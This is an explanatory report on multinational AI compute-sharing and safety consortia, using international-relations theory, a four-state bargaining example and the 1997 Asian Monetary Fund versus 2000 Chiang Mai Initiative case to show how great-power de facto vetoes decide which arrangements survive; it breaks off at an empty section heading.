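# Multinational AI compute-sharing and safety consortia, and how great-power vetoes shape which ones survive

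## What are multinational AI consortia, and what is a great-power veto?

A multinational AI consortium is a standing arrangement in which several states, or bodies they fund, share AI resources or coordinate AI research. Its basis can range from a treaty to little more than a joint statement. Members may pool computing power, compare methods for testing AI systems, or agree to keep supplying one another with chips and minerals. Developers in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, and American companies also supply most of the chips. Either country can therefore stop or reshape some arrangements it does not belong to. No formal rule grants this power, but it can amount to a veto for the states affected.

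### Why states think about sharing compute

Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts compute with the other two technical inputs, data and algorithms. People can easily copy a dataset or an algorithm, and governments struggle to stop them. Chips are physical objects, so suppliers can refuse to ship them and officials can count them. Very few firms know how to make them.

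To train a model, a developer repeatedly passes a huge amount of data through it and adjusts its internal settings until the outputs improve. Training takes more compute than any other stage of development. Copies of the trained model then run in data centres and respond to users, which engineers call inference.

The case for sharing is that training a model costs the same however many people use it. Ten countries that each train their own pay that cost ten times and get ten rather similar models, when they could train one together and pay once. Inference costs grow with the number of users, so each country would pay for its own. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led memo by 29 researchers, uses this reasoning to propose a joint programme to build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability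 available at the time.

Training a leading AI model is expensive, and the cost is growing fast. Abecassis and colleagues start from $480 million, the estimated cost of hardware and electricity, but not staff, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. They multiply this by 2.4 for each later year, the annual growth rate from 2016 to 2024, which gives about $1.1 billion for a leading training run in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The computing cluster costs more than the run. A leading one cost about $3 billion in 2025 and, at growth of 1.9 times a year, would cost nearly $21 billion in 2028. Abecassis and colleagues advise caution about these numbers in their memo's notes, and other forecasts are higher. Anthropic's chief executive, for example, expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to pay for failed experiments and then start again on the next model.

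A state with narrower aims could spend much less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), thanks largely to careful data selection. The argument for pooling is therefore much stronger for states that want their own general frontier model than for those that want a decent model for their hospitals or tax office.

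### Who has the compute

Abecassis and colleagues report that the United States has about 75% of AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. The American and Chinese figures are for May 2025 and originate with Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the inputs to AI. Epoch AI keeps a list of large clusters of GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. Its researchers record each cluster's country, owner, and number and type of chips, and use these to estimate its performance. For some sites, mostly planned ones, they have only a stated power supply, from which they infer the chips.

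The blueprint also has a chart, based on Epoch AI's data as of October 2025, that shows the United States with 1,079,000 "H100 equivalents" (a unit that expresses computing capacity in terms of Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip), China with 231,000, and the six other members of the G7 together with 79,000. Those six include Japan, Britain and Canada, which are outside the EU, so 5% for the EU looks, if anything, too high. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, put the EU's share below 5%.

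The list has large gaps. The chart's three groups add up to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, perhaps a twelfth of the world total of 17.1 million given by Stanford HAI, though the dates may not match exactly. The gaps are probably worst for China, which discloses little about its data centres. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese entries as lower bounds.

A 2026 estimate uses customs records instead. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Customs records can support such an estimate because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. The American share has risen from 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to an investors' newsletter,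 Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何. China's share was higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but many of them were weaker models.

The Chinese share is the least certain number here because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The American share seems more certain, since the cluster list and the customs records have different gaps but both give a figure near three-quarters.

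However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the 2025 paper behind the cluster list, cautions that a cluster's location does not establish who uses it, because customers can rent computing time from abroad.

The 5-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi will be built by the Emirati firm G42 and run with help from several American companies, yet a count of compute by location credits it to the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that neither a firm's headquarters nor the location of its operations proves government control. A state that offers a consortium the data centres on its soil may find that a foreign company owns them and has already rented them out.

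### Five kinds of arrangement

Consortia differ in what their members put in, and so in what a great power would have to withhold to stop them.

Joint model development requires the most from its members. In the Trillion Parameter Consortium, supercomputing centres and research laboratories from several countries work together on very large models for science and engineering. This work needs chips, data, scarce researchers and an agreement on what to build.

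Shared public computing requires chips, but its users don't have to agree on a common project. The EU's AI Factories programme, for example, lets users pursue their own projects on public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 GPUs.

Safety research and testing networks depend mainly on expertise and need little hardware to meet and publish. One example is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members work on how to measure what AI systems can do. Members of such networks cannot examine an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese.

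In a supply-chain club, governments coordinate on chips, minerals, energy and other things data centres need. Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is the main example.

United Nations bodies don't contribute chips or models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, assesses evidence on AI for all member states. Its influence depends on its standing, which a great power can damage by not taking part or by disputing the findings.

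### Vetoes, great powers and middle powers

A formal veto is a right under an organisation's rules that lets a single member block a decision. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council has one over its substantive resolutions. A body that decides by consensus in effect gives one to every member, however small. Formal vetoes are fairly easy to study, because a state that uses one usually does so on the record.

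A de facto veto is the ability to stop or reshape an arrangement without a formal right to do so. A state can exercise it by pressuring members, refusing to take part, or denying an input that the others cannot soon replace, most obviously chips. Stanford HAI reports that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia's products account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. The United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, and scarcity increases its leverage because a seller with more orders than chips loses little by turning a customer away. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding limit on the growth of AI compute.

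In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for AI chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. The aim was to cut off smuggling and other Chinese access to compute, and nothing in ChinaTalk's account suggests that officials had a consortium in mind. But if the four Southeast Asian countries wanted to build a shared cluster with American chips, they would now need Washington's permission to equip it.

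De facto vetoes are harder to prove than formal ones. Officials seldom publish their threats, and a project that collapses under foreign pressure may also have been short of money. A convincing case needs evidence that the great power objected, that it could act on the objection, and that the members changed course because of it.

A great power here is a state whose resources a consortium could not easily replace. In AI, that means the United States and China. China has frontier developers and a huge market that it can offer or withhold, but it cannot yet replace the United States as a supplier of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

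Scholars of international relations have never agreed on a definition of "middle power", as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Some define it by material and military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in multilateral institutions or how a state describes itself. Writers on AI often use the term for the most advanced economies other than the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues reject that as too narrow. They count any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can influence how others deploy AI through its market, region or laws. This includes Kenya and Nigeria. They treat France and Canada as boundary cases because France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models but, based on estimated compute, fall short of the frontier.

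When states pool resources, what they can contribute matters more than their power to regulate. Abecassis and colleagues therefore use the term "bridge powers" for countries that have substantial talent, data and computing infrastructure but lack the scale to sustain frontier development alone. This report similarly defines a middle power as a state with real AI talent, money or infrastructure that cannot match the United States or China on its own. The lower limit of this definition is debatable, since a country may have excellent researchers but hardly any chips.

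### What counts as survival

An arrangement survives if it continues to carry out its stated task. A great power may block a proposal before founding, or the backers may found it in altered form, with a smaller remit, different members or a link to a body that the great power already trusts. Once founded, an arrangement may be operating, dormant (it keeps its name and perhaps its website but does little) or dissolved. The same arrangement can be both altered and dormant, because "altered" refers only to how it was founded.

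Whether a consortium counts as operating depends on its task. A joint development project should have trained a model. A computing programme should have machines running and people using them, a testing network should have carried out tests, and a supply-chain club should have changed where someone buys or builds. A UN panel should have produced a report, preferably one that governments use.

A signed declaration meets none of these tests. A minister can sign one without committing a budget, a chip or a member of staff. The obstacles tend to come afterwards, when a parliament has to ratify, a treasury has to pay or a supplier has to obtain an export licence. A list of signed declarations would also be a biased sample. A great power has little reason to block a text that obliges nobody to do anything, so the list would include many arrangements that nobody had cause to oppose. It could also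 include defunct ones, because governments publicise launches but rarely announce that the meetings have stopped.

Europe's AI Gigafactories, a planned set of very large computing sites, have been slow to move from announcement to construction. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues wrote that five of them would each deliver more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported that the European Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in mid-2025 but had then postponed its formal call for proposals, and that no construction had begun more than a year after the announcement. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, went from its first delivery of Nvidia chips to about 100,000 in operation. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute Europe's delay to slow procedure and report no American obstruction,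 so a stalled project is not necessarily evidence of a veto.

Signatures show which governments are willing to appear together, and a conspicuous refusal to sign may be an early sign of opposition. A binding founding agreement, such as the one that states signed in Shanghai in July 2026 for the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), is stronger evidence of commitment than a communiqué. Money that arrives in the second and third years, after the ministers who signed have left their posts, is stronger evidence still.

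## How can a dominant power stop or reshape an arrangement it does not control?

A great power that dislikes a consortium can vote against it, stay out, pressure or reward one of its members, found a rival, deny it an input it needs, or join and change its design. International relations scholars developed most of the theory from cases in finance, trade, telecommunications and the United Nations, where decades of records are available. They disagree about whether an arrangement under pressure will collapse, adapt, or continue on worse terms for its members.

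### Voting against it and staying out

A great power can vote against an arrangement only if it has a seat in a body whose decisions affect it. Even without a vote in the consortium, it may have one in a parent organisation that must approve the plan or pay for it.

The other members may hold vetoes too, but these protect them less if the dominant power can act without them. *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten, 2001) uses game theory to study bargaining among states that all have vetoes, when one of them is a superpower that can also act without the rest. It shows that the superpower's outside option, which is what it would get by doing so, can help it obtain agreements that the others would otherwise have vetoed.

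As a simplified example, suppose states are choosing how far to intervene in a conflict, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (what the superpower wants), and another veto holder prefers 2. If a veto would keep intervention at 0, that state would veto a proposal of 7, because 0 is closer to 2. But if it believes the superpower will otherwise intervene alone at 10, it will accept 7, which is closer to 2 than 10 is. The superpower will also accept 7 if it would lose more by acting alone than by giving up the three points. It then gets an agreement, though usually not the one it would have chosen.

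The United States sidelined the Security Council when the Council did not support American policy in the former Yugoslavia and Iraq, according to *Controlling Institutions* (Stone, 2011), a study of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization and the EU.

A great power that stays out of an arrangement withholds whatever it would have brought, such as money, a market or technical knowledge, but this can have surprisingly little effect. In 1984 the United States demanded more say in UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, where it paid the largest share of the budget but had one vote like everyone else. It did not get its way and left, and UNESCO carried on without it for nearly twenty years. Serious reform came only in 1999, as Lipscy (2017) recounts in *Renegotiating the World Order*, although an American official had claimed that the threat of withdrawal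 would speed it up.

Lipscy argues that institutions are more likely to give way to dissatisfied members when they face more competition. Many kinds of donor can hand out development aid effectively, so a government that dislikes one aid organisation can take its money elsewhere. Financial crises favour a single large lender, which can monitor banks worldwide, raise a lot of money at short notice and give governments political cover for unpopular conditions. A threat to leave is therefore credible in development aid but much less so in crisis lending.

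In the early 1980s, Japanese officials threatened to withhold money from both the World Bank, which lends for development, and the IMF, which lends in crises. Japan had become the world's second-largest economy and wanted more votes, more Japanese staff and more recognition for its ideas about development. It got what it wanted much faster at the World Bank. The two institutions have a lot in common, so comparing them is a fairly good test, though it covers only two cases. *Explaining Institutional Change*, an earlier article by Lipscy, also uses their similarities.

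If Lipscy is right, an AI testing network should change quickly to keep a great power that threatens to leave, because a few governments with good researchers could easily start another network. Shared computing is harder to fit into his theory, because the United States has plenty of compute of its own, while the other members may have no other source.

### Pressing or rewarding one member

A dominant power can often influence one government more easily than a whole group. When Japan proposed an Asian Monetary Fund in 1997, for example, American officials lobbied individual governments against it. The best target is a member whose departure would leave the rest unable to reach the arrangement's goal. The dominant power can threaten that member over something unrelated to the arrangement, such as tariffs or military protection.

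Rewards can also work. *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) describes the deals that followed President Trump's tour of the Gulf in May 2025, which combined access to Nvidia chips with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. Ereli compares them to the arms diplomacy of the mid-twentieth century. He does not suggest that Washington was trying to break up a consortium, but it could make the same sort of offer to a country thinking of joining one.

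A great power that offers a reward must deliver it if the target accepts. It loses little if the target gives in to a threat, but if the target refuses, the great power must either carry out the threat, which may hurt its own exporters or alliances, or back down in public.

A dominant power can also use its influence in one organisation to gain cooperation elsewhere. According to Stone, leaders of poor countries often find that they can influence an international organisation only by asking a leading state, usually the United States, to intervene for them. Washington extracts political concessions in return. A government negotiating an IMF loan therefore has a reason to avoid annoying Washington over other issues, including an AI project.

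### Founding a rival

A rival organisation can change what a state gets by staying out, even if nobody threatens the state. Suppose a government's position is worth 10 to it before its neighbours form a bloc that draws trade and investment away from it. Staying out is now worth 4 and joining is worth 7, so the government will join voluntarily and still be worse off than before the bloc formed.

*Ruling the World* (Gruber, 2000) calls the neighbours' advantage "go-it-alone power". They would benefit even if the reluctant state never joined, so that state gains no leverage by refusing. Gruber developed the argument through European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. A government's signature on such an agreement shows only that it preferred joining to being left out. Rosecrance's review essay, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises this insight into why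 states join institutions they would resist under balance-of-power thinking. It does not accept Gruber's explanation of why states now do less to balance against stronger powers, or of why institutions have grown in strength and number.

The obvious way for a great power to use go-it-alone power in AI would be to offer chips through its own club, perhaps on the condition that members stay out of a rival arrangement. But middle powers can have go-it-alone power too. If a few of them can build something useful without the United States or China, their project does not depend on either country's consent.

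A great power can sometimes move a discussion to another existing body instead of creating a new one. Stone describes how the United States gained leverage in the G7 by threatening to take matters to smaller or larger groups. During George W. Bush's second term, many of the G7's roles passed to the G20. Stone thinks Washington managed this almost effortlessly because other governments had valued the G7 mainly as a club of America's closest partners. The United States lost some influence in the move, since the G20 includes large developing countries whose interests differ more from its own, and Stone expected the group to be less compliant.

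### Denying an input

A chokepoint is an input that one state or a few states control and others cannot soon replace. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why the world economy has produced so many. In a growing network, newcomers tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections. A payment service, for example, becomes more useful to each bank as other banks join. Over time, most traffic passes through a few hubs. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but a government with authority over one can use it to collect information on everyone who passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the "panopticon effect". It can also cut off selected users, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

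A government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub's operators orders. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers. The United States and its allies could both watch SWIFT's users and exclude them, as long as they agreed. On the internet, American authorities could make companies hand over information without the allies' consent, but they lacked the domestic institutions to demand another country's exclusion.

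A country can have this kind of power without having a large market. The Netherlands has a fairly small one, but its firm ASML has an effective monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. The power does not arise in every trade, because commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure are unlikely to have such hubs.

Ereli calls compute almost a textbook case of both effects. The chokepoint effect fits well, given American export controls on chips. The panopticon effect seems to depend on how a consortium gets its compute. A cloud company knows who rents its machines and roughly how much they use them, whereas a manufacturer normally learns much less about a chip after delivering it. A consortium that buys its hardware could also keep using it after an export ban, although the consortium would fall behind as its chips aged.

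Users can leave a hub, but the process is slow. Farrell and Newman point out that a challenger needs more than a better product. It also has to persuade many users to move at about the same time, because few will want to move alone.

### Joining in order to change the design

A great power may get more from an arrangement by joining it than by stopping it. Krasner (1991) argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that disputes over international communications were mostly about which form cooperation should take. An outcome lies on the "Pareto frontier" when nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse. Many outcomes can lie on this frontier, and states will disagree about which to choose.

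Suppose two groups of countries each have their own standard for safety tests. Both would rather share one standard than have two, but each prefers its own. If the larger group adopts its standard first and refuses to change, the smaller group does best to follow. It gains from cooperation, but less than if the larger group had given way.

Krasner found that powerful states did not always need to cooperate. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from a distance), power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles. They formed no "regime", meaning a shared set of principles, rules and procedures. They did form regimes for telecommunications and for dividing up the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the matter alone. Those rules later changed as the balance of power shifted.

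A leading state can also influence an organisation it belongs to without changing the written rules. Stone found that the IMF's weak Executive Board and strong management gave the United States a back channel to control the organisation. He expected Washington to use it mainly to get exceptions for important countries that needed money urgently, and he tested this on the IMF's own records of loan conditions. He concluded that American interests affected the size, terms and enforcement of IMF programmes.

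Other members put up with exceptions for the United States because it has good alternatives and might otherwise ignore the organisation. But each exception makes the organisation look less impartial, and Stone thought the IMF had already lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. Founders can also write the leading state's influence into the charter, as the founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat did by giving the United States a veto.

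### Where the theories disagree

In the kind of dispute Krasner describes, every state that cooperates does better than it would with no agreement, and power determines how much better. Gruber allows for members that wish the arrangement had never started. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to find out how members were doing before either the arrangement or its rival existed. If the researcher only compared members with states that had stayed out, members would appear better off in both cases.

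Voeten and Gruber both expect reluctant states to go along with a stronger one, but they differ on how much it has to concede. In Voeten's account, the superpower makes some concessions because it would rather not act alone. Gruber thinks the winners have less reason to compromise because they can do well without the reluctant states.

Lipscy's theory and Farrell and Newman's can lead to opposite predictions about the same organisation. On Lipscy's account, a new development fund that a great power opposes has a fair chance, because many donors can do this work and no existing institution can keep newcomers out. But under Farrell and Newman's theory, the fund's chances also depend on how it moves its money. If the great power can shut it out of the international payment system, the number of willing donors makes little difference. An AI research network that runs entirely on rented American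 cloud services could have the same problem.

Stone and Lipscy both explain a state's influence by its outside options. Lipscy expects a dissatisfied state with good alternatives to win changes in votes, staff and other visible forms of influence, whereas Stone expects a leading state to win exceptions while the formal rules stay the same. The IMF offers some support for both views. Its voting shares have favoured its original members for decades, while the United States has exercised much of its control informally.

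They also disagree about whether a dominant power will restrain itself. Stone expects a great power to hold back as its relative power declines, because it will need organisations that other states still regard as legitimate. Farrell and Newman describe hubs that reinforce themselves, at least in the short to medium term, so a government that controls one could keep using it for years before its users managed to leave.

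### An illustration with four states

In this invented example, four states want to train a model together. They hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 units of compute, 100 in total, and need 85. Each member gives up 5 to take part, whatever its size, and gains 12 if the group reaches the target, so a successful project leaves every member 7 better off. A state that stays out neither gains nor loses.

A great power now threatens one member with a loss of 10 if it stays in. The member thinks the great power will carry out the threat with probability *p*. If the member stays, it can expect 12 − 5 − 10*p* = 7 − 10*p*. If it leaves, it gets 0, so it stays only if *p* is below 0.7.

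The effect on the project depends on which state leaves and how high the target is:

| State that leaves | Units left | Target of 85 | Target of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 60 | Missed | Met |
| 30 units | 70 | Missed | Met |
| 20 units | 80 | Missed | Met |
| 10 units | 90 | Met | Met |

With a target of 85, the project needs all three larger states, so one sufficiently believable threat against any of them ends it. A threat against the smallest state has no effect.

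With a target of 60 units, no single state's departure ends the arrangement. The great power would have to use threats to drive out at least two states that together hold more than 40 units, either the largest and any one of the others, or the two with 30 and 20.

The other members might also pay the threatened state to stay. Even if punishment is certain, that state loses only 3 by staying, while the other three gain 21 between them. They could cover its loss and still have 18 left, so a threat of this size against one member might fail even when the target is 85. In practice, they would have to agree on who pays, and the threatened state would have an incentive to exaggerate its fears.

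The great power benefits from doubt about whether the arrangement will succeed. If members must pay their 5 in advance, even a state that nobody has threatened will pay only if it puts the chance of success above 5/12, or about 42%. A rumour that the largest member is about to leave might therefore stop the contributions.

The lower target also has a drawback. If the members publish the finished model for anyone to use, a state that leaves would save the 5 and still gain the 12, provided the others finish the job. Any one of the four states can do this when the target is 60, whereas none of the three larger states can when it is 85, because the project needs all three. If too many states try it, the project collapses even without foreign pressure.

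### Could the members' own disputes explain the failures?

Many international projects fail because the members cannot agree on who pays, who leads or who gets the benefits. The Doha round of world trade talks stalled this way. According to Stone, developing countries led by Brazil, India and China insisted on agricultural reform before they would discuss further liberalisation, while the industrialised countries blocked progress on agriculture. No outside power had to intervene for the talks to stall.

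Disputes over rank can be just as damaging. In 1926, Brazil and Spain announced that they would leave the League of Nations because it planned to give Germany, but not them, a permanent seat on its Council. The permanent members offered them "semi-permanent" seats that depended on election by the Assembly as a compromise, but both countries refused. Spain later changed its mind, but Brazil, as Lipscy notes, never came back.

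Any account that starts with great-power vetoes faces a serious objection. Great powers object to many things, so a historian who looks for foreign pressure will usually find some, and may then blame it for a failure that would have happened anyway.

Pressure and an internal dispute can also combine to end a project that would survive either one alone. In the four-state example with a target of 85, suppose the second-largest state is unhappy with its share of the work, so it expects to gain 6 instead of 12. After its contribution of 5, it is still 1 better off, so it stays. Now suppose the great power makes a threat that this state thinks has a 30% chance of being real, which is an expected loss of 3. Staying would now make the state 2 worse off, so it leaves and the project ends. If it were content with its share and expected to gain the full 12, it would still be 4 better off under the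 same threat and would stay.

To judge whether a project failed because of a great power's pressure or its members' own disputes, a researcher could start with the dates. Disputes are the more likely cause if members had already missed payments or failed to agree on a site before the great power objected. Pressure is more plausible if a government that had just committed money changed its position soon after a private warning. It also helps to know who left first. A state that depends on the great power for defence or exports, and that had been getting a good deal from the project, probably left because of pressure, while a state that had been getting a bad deal may have left without any.

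It would also help to compare projects that a great power opposed with similar ones that none did, because if the unopposed projects failed about as often, opposition probably made little difference. Another useful test is what members do after the pressure stops, since those that had wanted the project should try to revive it, perhaps under another name, while those that had fallen out probably won't.

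Public explanations are weaker evidence. A minister may blame foreign pressure for ending a project the government already wanted to drop, or blame the budget to avoid admitting that the government gave in. Cabinet papers and diplomatic cables are more reliable, but governments often keep them closed for decades, so researchers studying AI consortia will mostly have to rely on dates, budgets and interviews.

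## Why was the Asian Monetary Fund blocked when the Chiang Mai Initiative was accepted?

Between 1990 and 2000, East Asian governments tried three times to organise economic cooperation without the United States. Washington opposed the first two attempts, a trade caucus and a monetary fund, but accepted the third, a network of currency swaps, although it involved most of the same countries. Several officials involved have since described what they did, so these attempts are a fairly good test of whether a great power's objection decided the outcome.

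### The East Asian Economic Caucus

In December 1990, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, suggested an "East Asia Economic Group" to the visiting Chinese premier, Li Peng, according to Yang (2007). Its members would be China, Japan, South Korea and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and they would take a common position in trade negotiations. Mahathir presented it as a trade bloc that would promote global free trade. Kimura (2016) concedes in *Asian Expectations Toward Japan's Role in the Consensual Process of Regional Integration* that this sounds paradoxical.

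The US secretary of state, James Baker, publicly rebuked Mahathir. Washington also pressed Japan hard not to support the idea, as SUNS (1992), a bulletin on trade and development, reported. Japan was the obvious target because it had by far the largest economy in the region. In January 1992, Mahathir accused the United States of threatening other countries to keep them from supporting it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Malaysian Asserts Asian Economic Role*.

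Japan came to prefer Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), which included the United States. The South China Morning Post judged that the main obstacle to the caucus was fear of antagonising the United States, especially in Japan and South Korea. Another obstacle was that China, though it supported the idea, opposed including Taiwan and Hong Kong at the start. ASEAN recast the group as a caucus within APEC, but it still never became active.

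Within a few years, nearly the same countries were meeting for a different reason, to prepare for a summit with European leaders in March 1996. According to Han's *The CMI and CMIM* (2023), Thailand hosted an informal meeting of leaders from ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea in 1995. In December 1997 they held their own summit in Kuala Lumpur, on the sidelines of ASEAN's thirtieth anniversary. Terada's *ASEAN Plus Three* reports that many people believed Mahathir had finally got his caucus. Han mentions no American campaign against these meetings, which had so far produced little to object to.

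### Thailand's rescue and Japan's plan

By the end of June 1997, Thailand had spent over 90% of its foreign exchange reserves defending its currency, the baht, against speculators. On 2 July it let the baht float, and the currency immediately lost a fifth of its value. Thailand then asked the IMF for a loan.

The IMF normally let a country borrow up to three times its quota (the sum it had subscribed), or about $2.3 billion for Thailand. It made an exception and lent $4 billion of the $17.2 billion rescue. At a meeting in Tokyo on 11 August, Asian governments and Australia promised $10.5 billion, including $4 billion from Japan, and the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank covered the rest. American officials attended but offered no money. The United States had lent heavily to Mexico in 1995 after a hard political fight at home. Han reports the view that Congress would not have approved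 another large commitment to a country where America had less at stake.

The Thai package encouraged Japanese officials to propose something permanent. Eisuke Sakakibara, the vice finance minister for international affairs, wanted an Asian Monetary Fund that would pool part of its members' reserves. The Los Angeles Times' *Asian Nations Plan to Set Up Money Fund* (1997) put its size at up to $100 billion, nearly as much as that year's rescue packages for Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea, which totaled about $112 billion.

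By mid-September there were ten prospective members: Australia, China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. Japan left out the United States on the ground that it had not contributed to the Thai rescue. Han also attributes the exclusion to Sakakibara's personal wish for Japan to lead in Asia independently of Washington.

The fund would have had a permanent secretariat, monitored its members' economies, and lent in accordance with the IMF's adjustment programmes. Under those programmes, borrowers promise reforms such as raising interest rates or closing failing banks. Many Asian officials thought those reforms were making the crisis worse.

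### How the fund collapsed

Lawrence Summers, the deputy to US Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, telephoned Sakakibara in a fury. Sakakibara told Asia Times (2017) that Summers began, "Eisuke I thought you were my friend." The US argued that a second fund would duplicate and weaken the IMF. It also argued that Asian governments would avoid painful reforms if they could borrow on easier terms from their neighbours, and would take more risks if they expected an easy rescue, which economists call moral hazard. The IMF and many European governments agreed. Rubin and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote to APEC finance ministers to propose a framework for handling crises that would include the United States.

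The ten prospective members met in Hong Kong during the IMF and World Bank annual meetings of 20–25 September, with the United States and the IMF as observers. Japan, South Korea and most of the ASEAN governments supported the proposed fund, while China and Australia made general remarks and took no side. The ten reached no agreement. Japan's finance minister also raised the proposal with the G7, where Rubin secured a promise that Washington would take part in any further talks.

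Japan didn't give up immediately. On 1 October, a Finance Ministry official told foreign reporters that the plan was moving forward and that the fund would join only rescues the IMF had also approved. Sakakibara remembered two months of heated argument, after which "Larry prevailed" (*Eisuke Sakakibara*, PBS interview, 2001).

In November the United States brought 13 other APEC economies, including Canada, into the Manila Framework Group. The group had no pooled money or permanent secretariat. Members discussed each other's economies, with the IMF acting as a loose secretariat. If the United States wanted to replace Japan's plan with something harmless, it had done so within the first week. Interest faded as the crisis passed. The members stopped issuing joint statements in 2000 and disbanded the group in 2004, saying it had largely achieved its objective.

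China's silence had several causes. In *What Motivates Regional Financial Cooperation in East Asia Today*, Amyx (2005) describes how Japanese officials made a serious diplomatic mistake by first approaching Beijing through Hong Kong's monetary authority, only months after Britain had handed the territory back. When they did speak to China's central bank, its president could not commit himself before consulting the finance minister and others. Chinese officials asked Japan to wait, but Sakakibara thought there was no time and went ahead.

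China also had less reason to hurry, because its financial markets were largely closed to foreign money and the crisis had hardly affected it. It was negotiating to join the World Trade Organization and had to consider how Washington would react to Chinese support for the fund. In a 2017 Nikkei interview that VCCI republished, Sakakibara guessed that Beijing disliked that the initiative came from Japan.

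### What Washington accepted in 2000

By the autumn of 1998 the crisis had spread to Russia and Brazil, and a large American hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management, had collapsed. US officials now saw a threat to the whole financial system and had begun to appreciate Japan's efforts in Asia. In October, Japan announced the New Miyazawa Initiative, which offered $30 billion to five crisis-hit countries in return for a general commitment to economic reform. It included a $2.5 billion swap line for Malaysia, which had refused an IMF programme. In Malaysia, Japanese money replaced IMF lending, as American officials had feared the year before, but the United States still joined Japan in a separate recovery programme in November. Japan was lending its own money, country by country, and did not need the agreement of nine other governments.

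In May 2000 the finance ministers of ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea (ASEAN+3) met in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and agreed to build on Japan's swaps and a small existing scheme among the ASEAN countries. In these currency swaps, a country short of dollars gives its own currency to another central bank in exchange for dollars, and the two reverse the exchange later. Under the Chiang Mai Initiative a borrower could keep the dollars for 90 days and renew up to seven times, for a total of about two years. The swaps linked eight countries: China, Japan, South Korea, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand.

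Most of each loan depended on the IMF. A member could draw 10% of a swap line immediately, but it needed an IMF programme, or a good prospect of one very soon, to draw the rest. A country with swap lines worth $5 billion could draw $500 million immediately but would have to negotiate with the IMF for the other $4.5 billion.

Edwin Truman, the American representative at the Asian Development Bank's meeting that month, called a regional initiative "perfectly appropriate", though he added that the details could be a problem. The IMF's managing director supported it provided it remained a complement to IMF lending.

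| | Asian Monetary Fund (proposed 1997) | Manila Framework Group (1997) | Chiang Mai Initiative (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States a member? | No | Yes | No |
| Money | Common fund of up to $100 billion | No common fund | Separate bilateral swaps, $36.5 billion by 2004 |
| Permanent secretariat | Planned | None | None |
| Role of the IMF | Fund would lend only alongside it, according to Japan | Loose secretariat | Programme needed for 90% of each swap |

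Neither membership nor the IMF's role explains the change in Washington's attitude. The United States was not a member of the Chiang Mai Initiative either. The IMF link that the Japanese official described in October 1997 was, if anything, tighter than the Chiang Mai Initiative's, since it would have required the IMF's approval for all lending.

Perhaps American officials did not believe the promise. The detailed lending criteria were still unknown, and a fund with its own staff and $100 billion could have begun to set its own conditions. A set of swaps had no staff to do this. Swaps were also ordinary instruments that required no treaty. Han points out that the United States had concluded more than 115 of them between 1934 and 1995, so it could hardly object to this type of agreement.

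### From separate swaps to a shared pool

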